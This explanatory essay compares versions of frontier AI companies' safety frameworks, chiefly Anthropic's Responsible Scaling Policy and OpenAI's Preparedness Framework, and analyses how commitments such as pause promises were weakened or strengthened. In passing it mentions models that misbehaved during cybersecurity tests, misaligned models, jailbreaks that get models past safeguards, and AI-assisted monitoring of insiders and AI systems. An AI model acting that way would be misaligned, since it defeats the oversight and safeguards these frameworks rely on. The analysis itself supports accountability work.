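# How Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks Change Over Time and Why

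## What AI risk frameworks promise and how to read a revision

In an AI risk framework, a company that builds advanced AI models sets out how it will test them for severe dangers and how it will act on the results. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

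In *Silent Revision*, a comparison of framework versions at twelve companies, Zhu (2026) credits Holden Karnofsky with describing the basic design in 2024 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model proves able to do a certain dangerous thing, the company promises to have certain protections in place before going further. The company therefore has to name the kinds of danger it watches for (its risk categories), test for them, set the level of ability that counts as dangerous (the threshold) and choose the safeguards for that level. Someone also has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

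### One biological threshold, step by step

The steps below follow the second version of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, which is a convenient example. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun to rewrite this version by August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using the framework's thresholds to classify a new model on 1 September.

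OpenAI tracks a category of danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the AI ability to the harm, and a way to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, must have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons qualify. These criteria are worth checking in any revision, because changing them can change which dangers a company tracks.

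Within the category, OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it gives a novice, meaning anyone with basic technical training in the field, real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, every new model on the market would raise the baseline, and the next one would seem to add little. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, which has the same effect. Companies have been converging on help to non-experts as the key threshold in biology, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

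OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that counts as a warning sign. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions on how to fix failed laboratory work. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do. If the results are unclear, the company can use slower methods, such as studies in a real laboratory or red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model.

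Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. Test scores alone do not decide the outcome, because OpenAI allows for "holistic judgment". This discretion is probably needed, since tests often cannot clearly show that a model is below the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

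Once a model counts as High, OpenAI requires security controls around it, as well as protections against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. To show that the protections are sufficient, staff might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands attempts to trick it, that monitoring would catch an abuser in time, or that only trusted people have access. The advisory group weighs the argument and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

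OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could do all of the engineering work without a human. At this threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not ready.

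Nobody outside OpenAI has a vote in any of this, though the company will bring in outside testers for a deeper look "when available and feasible". At other companies, it can be unclear who decides even internally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of the leading companies, found that updated frameworks had become more complete but sometimes lacked clear decision authority, numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits.

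### Where the documents came from

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind presented the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024).

Four days later the British and South Korean governments published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a common set of promises by sixteen organisations. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate protection, explain how the signatory would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the signatory would not develop or deploy the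 model at all. Each signatory would set its own thresholds, with advice from trusted actors such as its home government.

The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", and that they would be open about any changes and give their reasons in public updates. When a signatory rewrites its framework, outsiders can therefore still hold it to its promise to explain why.

Four more companies signed later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Twelve of the twenty have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six signatories that have not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The other two are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The total was still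 twelve when Zhu collected the documents in 2026.

The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish. In Zhu's list of versions, seven of the twelve companies published their first framework in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Of the twelve, seven have issued at least one new version since their first. Anthropic has published nine versions in all, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver two each. Laws in California and the European Union now impose duties on companies that revise their frameworks, but the companies still write the text.

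### Comparing two versions

Version numbers do not reliably show what has changed. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file with an altered one at the same web address or under the same version label. Most new versions come with a revision account, the company's own statement of what it changed, such as a change log or an announcement. The most complete kind is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every word added or deleted. A substantive change is "silent" if the revision account does not identify it, whatever the company's motive.

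A reader can compare two versions of a framework one commitment at a time. A commitment is a statement, however strong or weak, that the company will do something. Definitions, descriptions of risk and remarks about what others should do are not commitments. For each commitment in the old text, the reader looks for the passage in the new text that covers the same matter, even if it has moved. Zhu sorts what can happen to a commitment into six outcomes, and the table adds examples.

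| Outcome | What the reader finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The same duty at the same force, perhaps in other words | Google still analyses the risk when a model reaches an early-warning level (2.0 to 3.0) |
| Strengthened | The duty covers more, starts sooner or binds harder | Google recommends tighter security for models at its biological threshold (3.0 to 3.1) |
| Weakened | The duty covers less, starts later or binds less | Google drops the figure "2x" from a threshold for faster AI research (2.0 to 3.0) |
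| Removed | No counterpart anywhere | Anthropic no longer promises to keep a list of further abilities that may need stronger safeguards (2.2 to 3.0) |
| Relocated | The duty survives only in another document or among recommendations | Anthropic's plans for security audits survive only in a compliance document (2.2 to 3.0) |
| Added | A duty with no forerunner | Google sets a threshold for harmful manipulation (2.0 to 3.0) |

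Much depends on the verb. Zhu ranks the verbs of obligation on a scale with four levels, from strongest to weakest:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", or a plain statement of practice in the present tense ("we test")
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

A company that writes "we will test" and does not test has broken its promise. If it wrote "we aim to test", it can say that it tried. If it wrote "we may test", it breaks no promise whether it tests or not. The present tense ("we test") belongs in the strongest category because, in a policy document, a description of standing practice reads as a promise to continue it.

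A company can keep the verb "will" and still promise less if it raises the threshold, narrows the range of models, gives the task to someone else, publishes less or softens the consequence of a bad result. Zhu reports that most substantive changes are of these kinds, so a search for softened verbs would miss them. In Zhu's scheme, a list that opens with "including" guarantees every item on it, so removing one is a substantive change. A list that opens with "for example" only illustrates a rule that holds without it.

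### A safety case that "will be" and then "may be" updated

Google DeepMind requires a safety case before the general release of any model that reaches one of the company's main danger thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case can go out of date after release, for instance when users find a way round the safeguards.

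Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) stated that the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" and whenever the company revised its analysis of the threats. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025) stated that safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", meaning monitoring of the model once it is in use.

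The verb fell two levels on the scale. The trigger also changed, from work Google had said it would do to a judgement of necessity, and Google did not say who makes that judgement. The evidence behind it became vaguer. In version 2.0, Google listed what a periodic review of safeguards should draw on, such as misuse incidents, continued testing and fresh analysis of threats. In version 3.0, it wrote only "post-market monitoring".

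Other parts of the same procedure became stricter. Google added that an internal governance body would review any material update to a safety case. It also extended the pre-release review from general availability to all external deployments. Google had already said in version 2.0 that the safeguards themselves, as distinct from the argument for them, "may be updated", so this apparent weakening was not new.

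Zhu codes the safety-case change as a weakening. When a commitment is strengthened in one respect and weakened in another, Zhu counts it as weakened and flags it as mixed. This convention is defensible, but a reader who cares more about internal review than about regular updating could weigh the passage differently. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google kept "may" and listed information about incidents as one possible reason for an update.

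### Learning or retreat

None of this shows that Google was wrong to change the passage. The companies wrote their first frameworks before any model had the abilities in question, so some of the original rules were bound to be unworkable or to address the wrong danger. OpenAI called its 2023 framework "a living document", and Google has written in successive versions that it expects its own to "evolve substantially". Keeping a bad test for the sake of consistency would make nobody safer. But a company that finds a promise burdensome can also say it is changing it because it has learned something, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether that is the real reason.

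Vague drafting makes it harder to tell adaptation from weakening. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' documents and found commitments so loose that it was difficult to determine whether a company had kept them. According to Zhu, they also observed that without change logs an outsider cannot tell whether a revision is an adaptation or a weakening.

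A company's stated reason for a change is useful only if it addresses that particular change. OpenAI dropped the risk levels "low" and "medium" in 2025, saying that they had played no part in running the framework. That reason is specific enough that someone could in principle show it to be false. For version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) cited lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice, which could explain almost any edit. By Zhu's coding, the announcement did not fully identify any of the commitments weakened in that revision.

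The timing of a revision is suggestive but hard to interpret. A company that relaxes a rule just as one of its models nears the threshold, or shortly before a launch, stands to gain from the change. But that is also when the company learns most about whether the rule makes sense. Suspicious timing is therefore a reason to examine the other evidence more closely, but isn't enough to support a conclusion on its own.

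The best evidence is usually whether an equivalent safeguard has replaced the old one, because a reader can check this by comparing the two texts instead of trusting the company. To be equivalent, the new safeguard must address the same danger about as strongly. Google's added review of safety-case updates only partly meets this test, because it applies only once someone has decided to make an update, which is now optional.

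There is a fair argument for Google's new trigger for updating a safety case. The old sentence seemed to require an update whether or not red-teaming had found anything, and a company with many models might sensibly prefer to update when the evidence warrants it. But that argument doesn't justify changing the verb as well, because Google could have written that the safety case *will* be updated when monitoring reveals a problem. On the wording alone, the revision looks more like a modest retreat than learning. Google may still update every safety case in practice, but outsiders can no longer hold it to that.

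## Anthropic's policy, from a promise to pause to published risk reports

Anthropic has revised its framework more often than any other company. The fifth version, released in February 2026, dropped the framework's best-known promise, which was to stop if Anthropic's safeguards were not ready. Anthropic made the change openly and defended it at length, so the dispute is mostly about whether it was right. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, is still current, and Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

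### The promise of 2023 and its first adjustments

Anthropic built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a certain ability. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. The company left the levels from ASL-4 upwards largely blank. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it was hard to choose the right safeguards for models several generations away.

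Anthropic originally promised to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the commitment covered both development and deployment and lasted through version 2.2.

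The first large revision, version 2.0 in October 2024, extended the interval between required tests for dangerous abilities from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and said the extra days had improved them. It argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. A three-day overrun hardly justifies doubling the interval, though Anthropic's explanation is specific and believable.

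Probably more important, Anthropic also admitted in the same account that it had not designed its tests in one area of risk to establish the safety margin the original policy called for. The margin, which Anthropic put at a factor of six, was meant to ensure that the tests gave warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous scale. Anthropic could not predict the margin confidently with its methods, so it relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and amended the policy to note the problem. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance.

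This revision kept the promise to pause. In the announcement, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two. The lower one covered models that could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one covered models that could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. The new version also added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

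Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed one footnote. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Before the change, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it promised to defend against. Now it excluded all sophisticated insiders, including a skilled employee acting alone. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

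Anthropic described the change accurately on its policy page and called it minor, but gave no reason there. A company may well discover what a standard requires in the last weeks before it takes effect, and stopping a skilled insider is very hard. But Anthropic mentioned no substitute for the protection it removed, and it seems to have met the standard partly by narrowing it.

### What replaced the pause

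Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such general promise. Anthropic now has one list of safeguards it plans to implement regardless of what other companies do, and a more ambitious list it believes would manage the risks adequately if the whole industry implemented it.

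Under the old policy, a missing safeguard blocked the next model. Anthropic has since moved these safeguards from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the industry, so a missing one no longer blocks a model, though Anthropic has promised to discuss publicly how far its own measures fall short. On the verb scale used to compare versions, the safeguards went from "will" to "recommend".

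Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps a conditional form of the pause in an appendix on competitors. Many frameworks have a competitor clause, which lets a company lower or adjust its safeguards because of what rivals do. Anthropic's clause determines when the company has to wait. It will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" only while it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

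If Anthropic is two months ahead of its rivals and cannot show that its new model is safe, it has to wait, but for two months at most. The duty to wait ends early if a rival catches up after three weeks, even though the model is no safer, and it never begins if Anthropic has no lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the clause could rarely delay Anthropic for longer than that.

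Anthropic added two kinds of publication. The first is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, most with target dates. Anthropic says these are public goals against which it will grade itself, not "hard commitments". The second is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. Each report must describe what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what protections are in place and how high Anthropic judges the overall risk to be. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances, which had not arisen as of February.

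Both are real additions, and Risk Reports require more of the company than its earlier publications did. But they require Anthropic to explain itself, whereas the old promise required it to pause.

### The case for the change, and against it

Anthropic begins its defence by saying that in 2023 it hoped the policy would force its own staff to build safeguards in time and that other companies would copy it. It says both happened. It developed filters that block dangerous biological content to meet ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

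Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, this public evidence of danger would move governments to act. The company says this did not work. Its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. Meanwhile, governments turned towards competitiveness and growth.

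That left the upper levels, where Anthropic had always expected to need help from governments. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that doing so would have defeated the purpose. Instead, it rewrote the policy before reaching those levels.

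In an interview with *TIME* that February, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said more bluntly that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made a more general argument in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that people want companies to make binding commitments, since a vague policy leaves room for motivated reasoning. But he argues that AI changes fast, and a company bound by an old rule may work on meeting it when something else would do more for safety. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not to change policies in general.

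Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had counted on "when making important decisions". He reads the new document as flexible by design, and therefore a weak guide to what Anthropic will do. Chris Painter, the policy director at METR, told *TIME* that Anthropic seemed to be going into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

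The dispute continued in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the statement as one of several signs of a break between the company and the AI safety community. The Next Web reported that month that the organisers cited the February decision and accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signatures are good evidence of lost trust, but weak evidence about whether the old rule was workable.

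The ambiguity of the tests, one of Anthropic's reasons for the change, is a real problem, but it did not make the old policy impossible to follow. In May 2025, when Anthropic was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, it applied them as a precaution. Ambiguity made the policy less effective at persuading governments, but it is a much weaker reason to drop a promise about the company's own conduct.

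Only the argument from competition could justify the change. If Anthropic stopped and less careful companies carried on, the world might be no safer, and Anthropic would lose its influence over how the others behave. Reasonable people can believe this. But a pause commitment is meant for the case where the necessary safeguards can't be put in place, and Anthropic had foreseen in 2023 that this might happen. By 2026 it had mainly learned that governments were not going to help, which showed that the promise would be harder to keep but did not reduce the danger it addressed.

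Some evidence suggests that Anthropic means what it says about acting together. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from November 2026, proposes laws to slow the most advanced AI development. Amodei prefers a rule that would block the training and release of new models until matching safeguards exist, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). This is close to the commitment Anthropic gave up, except that it would bind everyone. If Anthropic had just tired of the constraint, it would have little reason to ask for it in law, unless it expected the law never to pass.

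The timing is harder to interpret. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would not have forced an immediate halt, although it may look as if Anthropic moved the threshold as it approached it. Anthropic would have had to make a written case that the model's possible misalignment was under control, and it was already publishing a similar report for each new frontier model. Version 3.0 removed the more demanding requirements, set for higher capability levels, before they applied.

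Version 3.0 is a weakening, judged by whether an equivalent safeguard replaced the old one. Anthropic was unusually candid about the change. It gave its reasons, admitted which of its hopes had failed and didn't claim that the new goals were as binding as the old rule.

### How firm the promise had looked

Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic never bound itself as tightly as people thought. The company could always revise the policy, and had always warned in the text that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

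A footnote to version 2.2 partly supports him. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. A careful reader could therefore have known that the promise to pause was not absolute.

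But the exception was narrow, and Anthropic did not use it in February 2026. In its announcement, the company cited unclear tests, the political climate and the difficulty of the upper levels. The footnote lists none of these as grounds for lowering a safeguard, and Anthropic did not claim that a rival had crossed a threshold without protections. Even a careful reader of version 2.2 would therefore still have expected more of Anthropic than it went on to do.

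Most people did not read every word of the policy, and Anthropic gave them little reason to look for exceptions. It put the promise to pause in the first sentence and repeated it when announcing version 2.0. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, defended this kind of policy in an October 2023 post titled "RSPs are pauses done right". Staff and the public had good reason to expect Anthropic to keep the promise under ordinary competition, though not in every emergency, since competition was the obvious pressure on it from the start.

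### Four more revisions by July 2026

Anthropic changed the new policy four times in the five months after version 3.0 and published a redline each time. The table lists the main changes and the reasons given on the company's policy page.

| Version | Main changes | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Defines the AI research threshold more clearly; confirms that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Readers had found the wording unclear | Clarification |
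| 3.2 (29 April) | Gives the company's oversight trust power over outside reviews | None | Strengthened |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To "better track the threat model" | Unclear |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Rewrites the AI research threshold | To "better track the threat model" | Mixed |
| 3.4 | At least 200 employees, no longer all staff with regular clearance, must get the full Risk Report | None | Weakened |
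| 3.4 | Risk Reports may describe the risks as of an earlier date | To avoid rushed analysis of recent changes | Weakened |
| 3.4 | Public Risk Reports must show where Anthropic cut material | None | Strengthened |

The trust in version 3.2 is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission. Under version 3.0, Anthropic picked the people who would review its Risk Reports. The trust now has to approve the choice, can ask for a review that the policy would not otherwise require, and must receive regular briefings. Anthropic still proposes the names, so the trust can reject reviewers but cannot appoint its own. Even so, the approval requirement is the only change since February that takes a decision partly away from management. The trust has had less say over the policy itself. Under the rules in force before version 3.0, the board approved changes after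 consulting the trust.

Anthropic's new definition of the novel-weapons threshold may have made it harder to reach. In version 2.1, Anthropic asked whether a model would substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. By September 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it asked whether a model could functionally replace rare expert talent, which it considers the main obstacle to developing new weapons. This is more concrete to test, but a model could give experts a great deal of help without being able to replace one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the new threshold, "with some uncertainty".

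The AI research threshold has gone through more forms. In version 3.0 Anthropic set it at AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean that researchers would become twice as productive, and version 3.1 made clear that it meant twice the progress in what AI systems can do. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the current test. A company meets the threshold in one of two ways:

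- It has a model that could stand in for all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- It observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. The baseline is both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

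A threshold based on the fastest past period is probably harder to meet than one based on the 2018 to 2024 average. But the word "expects" lets the company act on a forecast before the acceleration shows up in its data. Anthropic adopted this wording a week before 15 July, the date to which its next Risk Report would apply. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, so the new wording did not put the threshold out of reach.

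### Roadmap goals and Risk Reports in practice

Anthropic reported the first results from its roadmap on 2 April 2026. It had met its goal of launching "moonshot" projects in information security, and replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. It had also finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither goal was difficult to meet, and launching the projects doesn't show that they will work.

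Anthropic's third, more ambitious goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks, meaning tricks that get a model past its safeguards, that would match everything the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme could find together. In February it had only "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but it archives the original wording of each goal it completes or meaningfully modifies, so outsiders can at least check whether the goal changed.

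EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded its roadmap in the 19 October edition, promising a new policy framework on the pace of AI development. The company now thinks that rules for releasing dangerous models may not be enough if nothing addresses how fast research itself proceeds.

Risk Reports have appeared on schedule, the first in February and the second on 14 August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August opens with the changes to the policy since the previous report, including both rewritten thresholds, and contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of the company's alignment assessment. After Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

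However, the public version is less informative than the private one. METR, which saw the full text, thought the published section on AI research understated how much progress had sped up. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then.

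### A threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic changed its account of this threshold twice in just over two weeks, in documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

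Anthropic had said a day earlier that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. METR (2026), which tested an early version of the model, also thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. Not everyone accepted Anthropic's reasoning. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this risk under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Zinner sees no contradiction between Anthropic's two statements, since one is about a model and the other is about where the research is going. But he points out that Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

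Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. Its Risk Reports must describe its progress and undergo outside review. The industry list contains stricter measures for the same situation, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

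Version 2.2 would have had harsher consequences. Its nearest equivalent was the upper AI research threshold, for a dramatic acceleration in scaling. Reaching it would have triggered a requirement for at least ASL-4 security, a standard Anthropic had never fully defined. Anthropic would have had to define and meet that standard, or pause. The two thresholds differ, so it isn't certain that Anthropic would have crossed the old one. But the pause commitment was meant for this kind of situation, which arose less than nine months after Anthropic dropped the commitment.

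Painter's worry about a danger that sets off no alarm looks partly justified. There was a definite moment, and Anthropic declared it, but in an amended share filing. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### What Anthropic paused at the end of November

Anthropic did then slow down, though not in the way many headlines suggested. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued that AI capabilities were improving too fast for work on safety to keep up. In his second essay, on 30 November, he described what the company had done about it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay in training, while Johnson's article presents a six-week delay to a release. Amodei in fact described separate steps:

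- **General release.** Anthropic has "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. This has pushed back some launches. Amodei gave no end date in describing it.
- **Use inside the company.** Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use during further testing, while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.
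- **Training.** Anthropic has put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The start moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that the company can improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights. The delay could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that models already on sale are unaffected. The words "general release" also seem to allow limited access. Anthropic already offers its Mythos models only to vetted customers, and Amodei's wording does not rule out adding a new model to that programme.

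The published policy does not appear to have required any of this. Amodei calls the steps "voluntary and unilateral" and says that Anthropic delayed the training "proactively", not because of an incident. The plans that took effect with the AI research threshold do not include a halt. The appendix on competitors could in principle require a delay, but only if Anthropic judged that it had a significant lead, and Amodei justifies this delay by a higher standard of safety. The policy does include a sentence, added in version 3.1, confirming that the company is free to pause when it sees fit.

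This gives Karnofsky's side of the argument some support, because a company without a binding promise to pause did pause, and not for the first time. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended Anthropic's record by pointing out that it had held back Mythos for four months.

The effect of the latest delay is less clear. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He expects a larger effect from a trial in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. If the company kept that up throughout the period of rapid progress, he thinks it would delay the full automation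 of AI research by about two weeks.

Some readers doubted that the training pause was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and needed its computers for the next stage of work on them. Another replies that such a public false claim would tempt an employee to expose it. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, which suggests that the pause is real. The company's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected much damage to the business.

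The pause on releases is supposed to last until the classifiers reach "the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic sets that standard and decides when the classifiers have met it. It could resume general releases at any time without breaking any commitment in version 3.4.

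## OpenAI's framework, loosened in 2025 and reopened after a security incident in 2026

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has not withdrawn its framework's promise to halt development if a model reaches the highest level of danger before the company has worked out adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra had reached that level. By then, the company had revised the framework only once, in April 2025, when it loosened several of the rules around the halt.

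### From four risk levels to two

OpenAI (2023) planned to grade every model as low, medium, high or critical for each kind of danger, once before adding safeguards and once after. The company could release a model only if the second grade was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower.

The weakness was in the second grade, which OpenAI planned to assign by repeating the same ability tests with the safeguards switched on. A model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge because it declines to answer, but a determined user may still be able to trick it into answering. In version 2, OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and dropped the second grade. It now assesses whether a model's abilities have reached High or Critical, and judges the safeguards separately.

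Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, had the same objection to the old method. In the subtitle of *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) called the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". He found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. But he thought OpenAI had made the standard too vague. Safeguards must now "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI doesn't say what level of assurance would be sufficient.

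OpenAI also made its Critical threshold harder to reach for biological and chemical weapons and easier to reach for cybersecurity. In 2023, a model counted as Critical if it would enable anyone to create a known biological or chemical weapon. Under version 2, such a model would count only as High, which does not trigger a halt. In cybersecurity, the 2023 threshold required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model could ever do. Version 2 requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". That change made it harder for OpenAI to deny in 2026 that Astra had reached the threshold.

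The table compares other rules in the two versions, and shows which changes OpenAI identified in its twelve-item change log.

| Matter | December 2023 | April 2025 | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Independent third parties "will" audit test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, "when available and feasible" | No |
| Tests on fine-tuned models | Required, on versions trained for the misuse in question | Mentioned as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release | No |
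| Preparedness team | A dedicated team runs the tests and reports monthly | No such team named | No |
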